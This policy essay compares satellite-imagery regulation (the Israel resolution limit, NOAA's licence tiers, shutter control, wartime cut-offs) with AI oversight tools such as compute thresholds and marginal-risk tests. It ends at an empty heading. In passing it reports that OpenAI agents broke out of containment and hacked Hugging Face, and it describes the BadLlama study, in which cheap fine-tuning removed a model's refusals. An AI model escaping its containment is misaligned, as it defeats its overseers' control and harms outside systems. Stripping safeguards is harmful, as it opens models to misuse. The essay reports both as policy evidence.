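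In the next review, Brothers and the office found 12 companies in eight foreign countries that operated satellites able to take images sharper than 2 m and offered images for sale. They asked 16 operators and resellers about images of Israel. Five sold images sharper than 2 m, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. The office obtained 12 sample images and had the resolution of each measured twice, independently. The sharpest had 0.4 m pixels, and the measured resolutions differed from the advertised ones by less than 10 cm.

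The review also exposed a gap in the law. American resellers do not need a satellite licence, so they could legally sell foreign images of Israel at any resolution, but American satellite operators could not sell their own sharp images of the country.

Officials announced the new limit in June 2020. The Commerce Department followed with a notice on 21 July, and its *New Limits on Satellite Imaging of Israel* gives the change as 2.0 m to 0.4 m. An image at the new limit has 25 pixels where there had been one, and rates a little above level 5 on the rating scale, up from about level 3.

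### What the delay cost

Zerbini and Fradley, who led the campaign, worked on a project that uses satellite images to find and monitor threatened heritage sites across the Middle East and North Africa. For many years, American satellites were its main source. At a resolution of 2 m, a looter's pit two metres across fills a single pixel and could be almost anything. At 0.4 m, it fills 25 pixels. Fradley wrote in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant* (2020) that the limit had directly affected the project's work.

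People who monitored construction and demolition in the Palestinian territories had the same difficulty. One of them said it was hard to tell a new house from a chicken coop in the coarser images. A coop measuring 6 m by 4 m covers six pixels at 2 m resolution and 150 at 0.4 m. Monitors could have bought sharper images from Airbus, but a small organisation that wants to check hundreds of villages every few months relies on free maps. The University of Oxford called the images of Israel and Palestine on services such as Google Earth poor and blamed the amendment.

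The limit therefore did the least to stop hostile governments, which could buy images from foreign suppliers. It may still have hindered armed groups that relied on free maps. But by the 2010s, its clearest effects were on researchers and monitors with little money. The change in 2020 did not immediately give them sharp images, because it allowed companies to sell such images but did not require anyone to put them on a free map. When asked whether its own images would improve, Google Earth referred the question to its suppliers.

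### Computing power as a legal threshold

AI law has also settled on a single number. Several laws use the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide which models need extra oversight. The unit is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. For most language models, a common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens,

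where a token is a word or fragment of a word. A model that uses a trillion weights for each token and trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations. This would occupy 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about four months, if they ran at 40% of their top speed.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses that threshold. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained or begun to train one, according to the National Law Review. Frontier developers must publish transparency reports and tell the state about safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone has died or been seriously injured. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that these include confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their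 own models internally.

New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, a figure made familiar by Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares these and other schemes, and notes that US bills often set a high threshold.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California figure. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

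This kind of threshold is weaker than a resolution ceiling. Before 2014, DigitalGlobe could not sell a 0.3 m image at all, while a company that passes 10^26 operations can still release its model if it meets the extra duties. But lawmakers chose the two numbers for similar reasons. Both can be calculated in advance, without agreement on what counts as dangerous. An engineer can work out a satellite's resolution from its telescope and orbit before anyone builds it. A developer can estimate how much computation a training run will take before it starts, and a regulator can check the estimate against the number of chips and the time they ran.

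### How the numbers go out of date

In December 2026 Anthropic published figures that cast doubt on the 10^26 threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) led with the same finding. Many of the models had used "considerably less", and the count includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

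Most of these models are therefore not frontier models under California's definition, even though several were among the strongest in the world when they came out. Anthropic probably qualifies as a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. But the duty to publish a report for each new frontier model would not cover its other models. A competitor that kept every model below 10^26 would have no duties under the act. The lower EU threshold probably covers most of the Claude models.

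Some outsiders had relied on computation not only for reporting rules but also for proposed international agreements that would monitor large clusters of chips. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for such agreements. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need, and guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had exceeded 10^26.

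Nesov's figures are guesses, but they show how a fixed threshold weakens as training becomes more efficient. Suppose training Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and better methods have since made training three times as efficient. A developer could then match it with 10^26 operations, the California threshold. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a model that once took ten times the threshold to train could be matched at the threshold in just over two years. The same law would then exempt models as capable as those it was written to cover.

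Resolution did not go out of date in this way, because a 1 m image taken in 2014 showed the same aircraft as one taken in 1999. The limit still measured roughly what it was meant to, but the market had changed, and customers could get the image elsewhere. Resolution has since become a poorer guide too, though more slowly. CSIS describes software that compares images of many bases over weeks or months and detects small shifts in the number of missile-loading vehicles, which an analyst looking at one picture would ignore. With such software, frequent images may reveal more than a single sharper one.

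An outdated resolution ceiling is too strict, so the companies it holds back have good reason to complain, but an outdated computation threshold can be too lax, and the companies that escape it have no reason to object. A low threshold such as the EU's also becomes too strict, because it continues to cover old models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, after much more capable ones have become cheap to train. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations by outside estimates.

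### Review dates and capability tests

California's legislature knew that the number might become outdated. Its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), acknowledge that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. Earlier proposals differed on who could update the definition. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to do so every year by regulation, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

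That power was dropped from the bill to win over opponents. A later California Assembly analysis lists this among several concessions, which also included no longer covering models below the computation threshold and removing the independent audits that would have started in 2030. Under the final act, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The EU kept more room to adjust. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act, and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk based on the model's capabilities. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it should not be classified that way.

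The limit on images of Israel suggests that a review date and the power to act are not enough. NOAA's office had both in 2018, and nothing changed. In 2020 it contacted sellers, obtained images and measured them, and found clear evidence that images sharper than the limit were already on sale. An AI regulator could do the same by testing the strongest models just below the threshold each year to see whether any can do what models above it could do when the law passed.

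Capability tests would measure the danger more directly, but they can only be run after at least some of the training, and they also go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the AI testing group METR, that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Once models pass nearly every task in a test, the test no longer distinguishes a strong model from a much stronger one. Someone then has to write harder tasks and find out how long skilled people take to do them.

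Kaplan discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after getting better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss falls when a company finds a more efficient method, so it would reflect progress that a 10^26 threshold on computation misses. But it does not reflect what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when it is trained to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

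None of these measures would fix a law that requires too little of the models it covers. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold depends on the kind of harm done, not the computation used.

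In November 2026 California published recommendations that would make the 10^26 computation threshold less important. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training, development and deployment, and state power to order a shutdown in an emergency. These measures would cost small developers more than a high threshold does, and they risk writing the wrong tests into law. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), rules made too early may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. A computation threshold could still help under such a system as an easy way to decide which models to test first, provided that models below it can also be called in for testing.

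## How can a rule allow for what rivals already offer?

To keep a fixed limit such as 2 m or 10^26 operations up to date, officials have to reopen the argument each time. In 2020 the US government tried to write a rule for private satellites that would adjust as the market changed. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), which took effect that July, bases the restrictions on a satellite on whether somebody else already offers the same kind of data, and sets no general limit on resolution.

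### From risk to availability

NOAA's first draft rule, in 2019, would have used technical criteria to sort satellites into low-risk and high-risk groups and attached permanent conditions to the high-risk ones. Companies objected that under such cautious criteria, nearly every commercial satellite would count as high-risk. Many thought the draft would set the industry back, perhaps by decades. Several companies and NOAA's advisory committee on remote sensing proposed sorting satellites by what was already on the market.

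NOAA agreed because foreign competition had grown so much. Limits on American companies protected much less once customers could buy images from foreign operators. There were no private imaging satellites when Congress passed the 1992 act. By 2006 there were 25 US licences and about 29 foreign systems, and over the next 14 years foreign operators launched or planned more than 250 others.

Basing the limit on what foreign companies already sold caused a different problem. In 2020 American radar companies could not sell images finer than 0.5 m, while some foreign competitors sold 0.24 m images. If NOAA had moved the American limit to 0.24 m, a foreign company could still have won customers by selling finer images, and US industry would have been "no better than tied for first place". NOAA therefore decided to restrict new American products only briefly, while the government worked out how to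 protect itself from them. It expected foreign companies to sell similar products soon anyway.

### What each tier means

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) places every applicant's satellite in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Who else offers the data | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppliers without a US licence, mostly foreign | A legal minimum, including inspections, yearly certification and the limit on images of Israel |
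| 2 | Only US licensees | The Tier 1 conditions, plus shutter control and limits on photographing other spacecraft |
| 3 | Nobody | The Tier 2 conditions, plus any temporary ones written for that satellite |

A Tier 1 satellite might still cause harm, but NOAA reasoned that it "cannot prevent the harm that such systems might cause", because a buyer denied American images could get the same thing abroad. For the same reason, Tier 1 companies do not have to obey shutter control orders. In Tier 2, an order to a few American companies could cut off the whole world's supply, so the government can give one in an emergency but otherwise leaves the companies alone. They must be able to encrypt their data as soon as an order arrives, and inspectors may ask them to prove that they can.

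The rule depends mainly on two definitions. Data are "available" if someone other than a government can get them readily and consistently. They are "substantially the same" if a customer would accept one product in place of the other, considering sharpness, colour bands, how often the satellite passes and other factors. NOAA deliberately based the test on markets, which the Commerce Department is used to assessing, rather than on whether two images pose the same danger.

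NOAA also bases a satellite's tier on what it can do, not on what its owner plans to do with it. A company that could take 1 m images but promised to take only 5 m ones would be in the tier for 1 m. NOAA doesn't count what customers could make by processing the images or combining them with other data.

A satellite can move to a less restrictive tier when competitors offer comparable images, but it does not move back if those competitors disappear. NOAA's example is an American satellite that takes short-wave infrared images with 10 m pixels. If only American companies sell such images, the satellite is in Tier 2. Once a foreign company sells them too, the satellite moves to Tier 1, and it stays there even if that company later goes out of business. This gives investors certainty, but the government could lose its emergency power over images that once again come only from American satellites.

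### How the regulator knows what is on sale

The licensing office publishes a list of the best data it has found on the market, which it draws from public sources. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Tier Categorization*, it updates the thresholds at least quarterly and invites companies to send in evidence of what others sell. NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2021) gave these figures for the third quarter of that year:

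| Type of image | Best available from abroad | Best American |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white | 0.40 m | 0.25 m |
| Colour bands | 0.7 m | 0.81 m |
| Short-wave infrared | 20 m | 3 m |
| X-band radar | 51 bits per square metre | 1,619 bits per square metre |

The list is only a starting point, because the office also considers factors that can't be put in a table. The list also omits some existing satellites. India's Cartosat-3 takes 0.25 m images, as sharp as the best American ones, but the office left it out because access to its data was "very constrained".

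Whether two radars count as comparable can depend on the measure used. X-band is a range of radio frequencies that many imaging radars use. The office compares X-band radars by information density, which combines image sharpness with how clearly the signal stands out from the noise. It treats results within 25% of each other as comparable. By that measure, the best American radar was about 32 times better than the best foreign one, so it was plainly new. But the list also gives resolution along the radar beam, which was 0.25 m for the American system and 0.29 m for the Italian one. A regulator who compared only those two numbers, which differ by 16%, might have put both systems in the same class.

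### One satellite, step by step

Suppose an American company had applied in late 2021 to launch a satellite that takes black-and-white images with 0.3 m pixels and can photograph any place once a day. The sharpest foreign images on sale had 0.4 m pixels and came from a South Korean satellite that passed over a place about every three days. The American images would have 1.8 times as many pixels for the same ground and be available more often, so the office would probably not treat the two as substitutes. The Indian satellite would not count. But other American companies already sold 0.25 m images and could photograph a place at least daily, so the new satellite would be in Tier 2, with shutter control but no limit on what the company could ordinarily sell.

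If its pixels were 0.15 m wide instead, it would be in Tier 3, because nobody would be selling anything similar. The Departments of Defense and State could then ask for temporary conditions, such as a limit on the resolution of images sold to private customers. Suppose the office told the company on 1 March that its application was complete. The office would have to choose a tier by 8 March. If it notified the two departments that day, they would have until 29 March to propose conditions. The office would have to decide on the licence by 30 April, 60 days after 1 March. If it missed that date, the company could demand a licence and would normally get one within three days.

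The office may refuse a licence only if it has specific, credible evidence that the company will break the rules. It may not refuse because a satellite is too capable or too dangerous. The temporary conditions are therefore the government's main protection against something new, and the office is supposed to make them as narrow as possible. It asks whether the risk is specific and compelling, whether the condition would work, and whether the government could deal with the risk in a less restrictive way.

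This check is weaker than it looks, because the office must accept the Defense or State Department's findings on each of these questions as final unless it takes the matter to a formal dispute between departments. This deference is defensible, since the Commerce Department knows little about matters such as hiding submarines, but it lets the department that asks for a restriction largely decide whether the restriction is necessary.

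The time limit is a stronger check. A temporary condition may last one year from when the company first delivers images good enough to evaluate the satellite, so delays before launch do not shorten it. The office can extend the condition twice, by up to a year each time, if the department that wants it shows it is still justified. After three years, the condition can continue only if the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State requests it, and neither may delegate that request. The government also gave up the power to add conditions after issuing a licence, except when a company asks to change its licence or breaks the rules.

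### What happened when the first conditions ran out

The first set of Tier 3 conditions expired on 19 July 2023, one day short of three years after the rule took effect. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023), the regulator removed 39 conditions, including all those on X-band radar. For certain kinds of imaging that had been limited worldwide, companies could now take and sell images of all but 1% of the Earth's surface. It also dropped some limits on imaging the same place in quick succession and on imaging other objects in space.

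Umbra, an American radar company, could immediately sell sharper images. Its satellites could resolve about 16 cm, but it had not been allowed to sell anything finer than 25 cm to ordinary customers, as SpaceNews (2023) reported. The New Atlantis gives 16 cm as the new limit for that year, but that figure was the best Umbra's satellites could do. An image at 16 cm has about 2.4 times as many pixels as one of the same area at 25 cm.

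The change also let Umbra sell sharper "complex data" to more customers. Every radar image starts as complex data, which record both the strength of each echo and its phase, or position in the wave cycle. Analysts can compare the phase from two passes to detect small movements of the ground. Todd Master, Umbra's chief operating officer, explained in Breaking Defense's *NOAA eases licensing restrictions on commercial remote sensing* (2023) that the company could previously sell complex data finer than 25 cm only to the US government. The resolution of a radar image varies with the angle between the satellite and the ground, so some images came out slightly too sharp to sell to anyone else. Umbra had to keep these apart from the rest, and scientists who wanted the data could not have them.

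A Commerce Department official told Breaking Defense that the removals showed "a healthy process". They showed that the deadline worked, but it is less clear that the yearly reviews did, because the first set of conditions lasted almost exactly as long as the rule allowed without a request from a cabinet secretary. A few conditions lasted longer because the Secretary of Defense asked for them. He must justify them again every year, but the office has not published what they are or which companies they affect.

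### Objections from the military and from companies

In 2020, the Defense Department worried most about radar, according to Breaking Defense's *Commerce Slashes Restrictions on Remote Sensing Sats* (2020). Armed forces cannot hide from radar by waiting for darkness or bad weather, and the department feared that sharp radar images would reveal secrets about military bases to foreign governments. It also worried about companies photographing other spacecraft, since some military satellites may be disguised as debris. But several officials thought the military would gain from looser rules, because it could buy images of other countries' satellites for less than it cost to collect them itself.

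A more general objection to relying on availability is that even when an image is already on sale abroad, a second seller can lower the price, photograph more places and serve customers whom the first one turns away. The rule partly allows for this by comparing how often satellites pass overhead, but it compares products one at a time, so it does not account for what a buyer could learn by combining images from every company it has released from restrictions.

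Companies liked the rule more than the way it was run. The average license review fell from 48 days in 2020 to 14 days in 2023. But the 60-day clock starts only when the application is complete, and companies complained that the consultation before then was unpredictable and opaque, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs Briefing to ACES* (2024). The office had little capacity to speed things up. Payload's *The Future of CRSRA With Its New Director* reported that the office had four staff in the months after the 2023 removals. The Satellite Industry Association's *Remote Sensing* praises the tiers but calls for regular reviews so that outdated restrictions do not hold American companies back.

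Officials had also hoped for as many Tier 2 licences as possible, according to the 2024 briefing. In that tier, American companies sell data that foreign companies cannot, and the government can still stop them in an emergency. There were six Tier 2 licences in late 2021 and none in early 2023, when 71 satellite systems were in Tier 1 and 23 in Tier 3, so only about a quarter of licensed systems were subject to shutter control. When the temporary conditions expired later that year, some of the 23 should have moved into Tier 2, because their data became available from American companies. The briefing still listed the rule's effect on national security, industry and foreign partners as an open question.

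### Changes proposed since 2025

Congress has so far concentrated on making the decisions more visible. *H.R. 1325* (2025), which the House passed that March and sent to the Senate, would require an annual list of all applications and licences by tier, with the reason for each tier decision. The list would help outsiders judge whether the office was slow to notice foreign products, but the bill would not change the test.

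The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (March 2026) could affect Tier 3 more directly. It proposes a voluntary certificate for new activities in space, such as repairing satellites or running data centres in orbit. Ordinary imaging satellites would not be eligible. But if a Tier 3 licensee also needed such a certificate, the licensing office could rely on it instead of asking other departments again about temporary conditions to address the same concerns.

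That would save a company from answering the same questions twice, though the certificate could take 120 days and a licence takes at most 60. In *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, Swope (2026) warned that the scheme might add to the burden it was meant to reduce. The government was still moving ahead with the scheme in September, according to Morgan Lewis' *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026).

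### Marginal risk as the AI version of the test

In AI policy, the closest equivalent to foreign availability is marginal risk. If a person can already get certain instructions from a search engine or an older model, a new model that gives the same instructions adds little danger, and restricting it would lose its benefits while preventing little harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out steps for assessing marginal risk. A researcher describes the threat, estimates how large it already is without open models, and assesses how well existing defences handle it. The researcher then gives evidence of the risk that open models add, assesses how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The paper checks earlier studies of misuse against these steps and finds that most left some out, usually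 the comparison with existing tools.

The US government adopted the idea in July 2024, in a study required by Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* compared open-weight models with closed ones and with other existing technology. It came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which is part of the Commerce Department, like the office that licenses satellites. The agency concluded that there was not enough evidence to restrict open weights at the time, and recommended that the government collect and assess evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

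The two tests are related, but they can give different results. The satellite rule depends on whether a customer would accept one product in place of another, while marginal risk depends on what an attacker could newly do. A Chinese model might replace an American one for most office work and still be much worse at finding security flaws. It would then be a substitute in the market, but the American model would still add risk. The opposite can also happen if two models have different customers but are equally good at explaining how to make a poison.

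The main criticism of marginal risk is that many small increases can each look harmless but add up to a large one. Suppose a government allows any release that raises the chance of a serious attack by no more than 5% over what existing tools permit. Each new model then counts as an existing tool when the government judges the next one. After 15 releases that each add the full 5%, the chance has doubled, although every release passed. The US limit on the resolution of satellite images went from 10 m to 0.25 m in similar steps.

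Companies can also use each other's releases as excuses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, allows the company to loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions include announcing the change and checking that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. But if several companies had such a clause, the least careful of them could set the standard for the rest.

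A rule could measure risk from a fixed date, so that small increases add up in the official count as they do in the world. Or it could set an absolute limit on a few abilities, whoever else offers them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration seemed to accept part of this criticism, since it warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another. Like a ceiling on image resolution, however, an absolute limit binds only the companies within a government's reach. It makes most sense where rivals do not yet sell the same ability and might not soon.

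### How far behind open models are

Measuring how far rivals lag helps estimate how soon their version will come. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind.

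These estimates rely on well-known tests, and developers may tune a model to do well on them, which makes it look closer to the leaders than it is in ordinary use. The estimates also compare only models that the public can use, and the leading companies have stronger ones that they have not released. An average across benchmarks can also hide a longer or shorter lag in one dangerous ability.

Even so, the satellite rule's time periods would be too long for a lag of a few months. If open models catch up in three months, a 60-day review would use up two-thirds of the time in which a restriction could help. A three-year temporary condition would last long after anyone could download an equally capable model. The right period for AI would be months, and defenders would have to use it to fix vulnerable software or prepare in other ways.

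According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026), two Republican House committee chairs reported in November of that year that American start-ups and large firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. The chairs wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

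The second recommendation resembles NOAA's reasoning in 2020, that a government has more influence over a market its own companies lead. That reasoning is less convincing for open weights. When customers choose an American satellite company over a foreign one, the US government can still order that company to stop in some circumstances. It has no such power over an American model that people have downloaded, although it may avoid some risks of depending on a Chinese developer, such as hidden flaws in the model.

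### Why a release cannot be undone

Even a large model's weights can be stored on ordinary equipment. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, about the capacity of a cheap portable drive. People who download the weights can copy them to their own machines, share them directly with others or put them on servers in another country. The developer can delete its own copy and withdraw the licence, but neither step removes the weights from anyone else's computer, and the model keeps working without any connection to the developer.

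In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them on a public forum, as The Verge (2023) reported in *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Meta asked websites to take down copies and links, but the file kept circulating. The company had checked who asked for the model, but those checks couldn't stop it from spreading once a single recipient passed it on.

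Users can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) describes retraining one of Meta's later models for less than $200 so that it stopped refusing harmful requests but kept its general abilities. A fair comparison should therefore be between what a closed model will do with its safeguards on and what an open model will do without them.

### Three models in the three tiers

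The satellite tiers can be applied to models that people were using in late 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from October 2025, would almost certainly be in Tier 1. It was not among the strongest models when it came out, and by late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models had had over a year to pass it. Restricting it would achieve little if people could download one of those instead. The Chinese models would have no tier themselves, because their developers would need no American licence, but they would set the standard for assigning tiers to other models.

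OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would be in Tier 2. Epoch AI found on 17 November 2026 that Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and that no foreign or open-weight model was as strong. Since both companies run their models on their own computers, an emergency order to both could in principle cut off everyone's access to models this capable.

Fable 5.2 would have started in Tier 3. When Anthropic released it on 9 November, it scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, beating the previous record of 169. Eight days later another model had matched it, so it would have moved to Tier 2. The satellite office has seven days to choose a tier, so a government that copied its procedure could have classified the model only a day before its tier changed. A regulator would do better to classify models before release, using the developer's own tests, and to prepare the temporary conditions in advance.

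An AI rule would also need a separate standard for each dangerous ability, much as NOAA has one for each type of sensor. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are level on the overall index, but one of them may be well ahead in biology or hacking. The AI rule should also give credit for safeguards. The satellite rule would not, because NOAA judges what a system can do and ignores what its owner promises. That makes sense for a camera whose owner may change its plans. The same approach to AI would treat a carefully guarded model like an unguarded one of equal ability, so the rule would give its developer no reason to spend money on safeguards.

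Restricted models raise a similar difficulty. NOAA does not count data as available while a temporary condition keeps it off the market, so a second satellite with the same ability also goes in Tier 3. Two AI companies could each have an equally strong model that only vetted customers may use. It would be reasonable to treat both models as offering something new if the vetting works, because an attacker could get neither.

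The scheme works least well when a company publishes a model's weights. If OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra online for download, an order to stop serving it would have almost no effect, and Fable 5.2 would drop to Tier 1 in practice because anyone could get an equally capable model. OpenAI's decision would end the government's emergency power over both models. NOAA's rule that tiers only ever loosen would at least fit this case, because downloaded weights remain available even though a foreign satellite company can go bankrupt. A tier system for AI would therefore have to treat publishing weights as a separate step from offering the model online, and review that step in advance.

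## How have governments cut off satellite images in wartime?

In an emergency, the US government can order operators of private satellites in Tiers 2 and 3 to stop taking or selling images, but there is no public record of any administration doing so. Officials have used other methods. In 2001 they bought exclusive rights to the sharpest commercial satellite's images of Afghanistan. In 2025 they locked Ukraine out of an online library of images the US government had paid for, and in 2026 they asked American companies to withhold images of a war in the Middle East.

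### What a shutter control order involves

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary of Defense and the Secretary of State can start an order restricting satellite images, and neither may delegate the decision. The Secretary of Defense may do so in a period of increased concern for national security, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Secretary of State may do so to meet international obligations or protect foreign policy interests. The secretary who makes the decision describes the interest at risk and the restrictions needed, and the Commerce Department must notify the companies immediately.

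The Secretary of Commerce can normally argue against the restrictions beforehand, unless the other secretary decides the matter is too urgent. A Commerce Secretary who still disagrees has to impose them anyway and take the objection to the president's national security adviser. Officials are supposed to make every effort to settle the dispute within seven working days, if necessary by asking the president.

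An order should cover the smallest area and last for the shortest time that will protect the interest at risk. It can delay images, reduce their quality or obscure part of them instead of stopping a satellite from taking pictures, and officials must consider these milder measures. But the rules set no limit on how long an order can last and do not require anyone to tell the public about it. A company can appeal against its tier or a licence condition, but the list of decisions open to appeal does not include these orders. The rules also bar appeals to the extent that they involve military or foreign affairs.

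The exemption for Tier 1 companies could backfire in a war, because foreign suppliers may withhold images too. American Tier 1 companies could then be the only sellers left, and the government would have no power under their licences to stop the sales.

### Why there is no record of an order

Doug Loverro, a former head of space policy at the Pentagon, gave Breaking Defense two reasons in 2021 why no administration had used the power. It was unclear how much legal liability the government would take on. And if the government had banned images of a whole region, news organisations would probably have sued under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of the press, and might well have won.

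The Supreme Court has long held that the government can almost never ban a publication in advance, according to Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism*. An association of radio and television news directors had said it would go to court the first time the government used shutter control. The government could answer that satellite companies accept shutter control as a condition of their licences. That argument would be weaker against news organisations, which are the most likely to sue, because they buy the images without holding a satellite licence themselves.

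No public evidence suggests that this changed in 2026, when one company said it was complying with a request and another said it was following its own policy. A secret order is possible in principle, since the government doesn't have to announce one, but a company would find it hard to hide the effects from its customers.

### Buying every image of Afghanistan

On 7 October 2001, the day American air strikes on Afghanistan began, the Pentagon's mapping agency took over the supply of images of the region from Ikonos, a Space Imaging satellite with 1 m pixels. Under the contract, the company could not "sell, distribute, release, share or provide" the images to anyone else, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. News organisations had been paying $500 a picture, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *U.S. military takes over satellite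 photos of Afghanistan* (2001).

The agency paid $20 per square kilometre for at least 10,000 square kilometres, and could renew the contract every month. UPI (2001) reported that when the agency renewed it on 5 November, it gained the right to end the deal at any time and said the public would not get the images before 5 January 2002. The minimum payment was $200,000, but UPI valued the first deal at more than $1 million and AFCEA at more than $1.9 million, so the agency probably bought far more than the minimum. At that price, $1.9 million would pay for 95,000 square kilometres, about a seventh of Afghanistan, although the exclusive rights covered the whole country.

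The pictures were useful to the agency. Jeffrey Richelson, an intelligence expert, estimated that they gave the Pentagon about 15% more imagery. The pictures were also unclassified, so American officers could show them to new and untested allies without revealing what spy satellites could do. But the agency didn't need exclusive rights for any of this, because it could have bought copies and let newspapers buy them too.

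Space Imaging's spokesman called the deal "a sound business transaction". Robert Ménard of Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, called it "disguised censorship" in a letter to the Secretary of Defense, and UPI called it "checkbook shutter control". The deal affected newspapers in the same way an order would have, but the company had agreed to the terms and been paid, so it had no reason to sue. To challenge the deal, news organisations would have had to persuade a court that a purchase was a form of censorship.

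The terms UPI reported kept the earliest images from the public for at least three months. *When Washington Closes the Shutter* (Kruczek, 2026) puts the whole episode at about five months. Either way, the public could not see detailed commercial images of the war's first weeks while the fighting was going on.

The method worked because almost no other images were for sale. The main alternative was France's Spot Image, whose images had 10 m pixels, and the French government barred it from selling any images of Afghanistan, according to FlightGlobal. When American forces invaded Iraq less than two years later, the mapping agency did not try to buy up the images, because foreign companies were already selling them. The Iraq case contradicts Kruczek's claim that Washington has used shutter control or "its financial equivalent" in every significant military operation since 2001.

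By 2026 the cost would have been a problem too. At the 2001 price, buying images of all of Iran once would have cost about $33 million, and buying new ones every day for a month would have cost nearly $1 billion. The government might have negotiated a lower price, but it would have had to pay several American companies and would still have had no control over foreign ones.

### Locking Ukraine out of a shared library

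The US government also buys commercial images to share with its allies. Since 2011, its mapping agency, now called the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has run an online library known as GEGD. The library has more than 400,000 users, and more than 55 partner countries have access, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025). Maxar, now called Vantor, hosts the library, but the images come from several suppliers.

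In early March 2025 Donald Trump paused military aid to Ukraine. CIA director John Ratcliffe said the United States had also suspended intelligence-sharing, Arab News reported. On 7 March Maxar confirmed that Ukrainian accounts in the library no longer worked. Maxar attributed the decision to the government, although DW titled its report *US company Maxar blocks Ukrainian access to satellite imagery* (2025).

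Ukrainian users began to regain access on 12 March, a day after talks between the two countries ended the wider suspension, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025). The cut-off therefore lasted at least five days. That is a long time for an army choosing targets or looking for an enemy's reserves, though legal disputes usually take longer.

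Companies could still photograph Ukraine and sell the images, including directly to the Ukrainian government. The US government had only stopped sharing the images it had bought. It didn't need a licence condition or the companies' consent to do this, and Ukraine had no obvious way to appeal. In 2001 the stated aim had been to protect a military campaign, but the 2025 cut-off was part of a policy towards Ukraine itself, which the United States had been helping.

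Buying images directly only partly replaced the library. A government that needs images urgently has to find the money, agree a contract and wait its turn for the satellite, while the library gave its users images that someone had already ordered and processed. Countries that rely on such a library save a lot of money in normal times, but whoever buys the images for it can withdraw access at any moment.

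### How the 2026 restrictions grew

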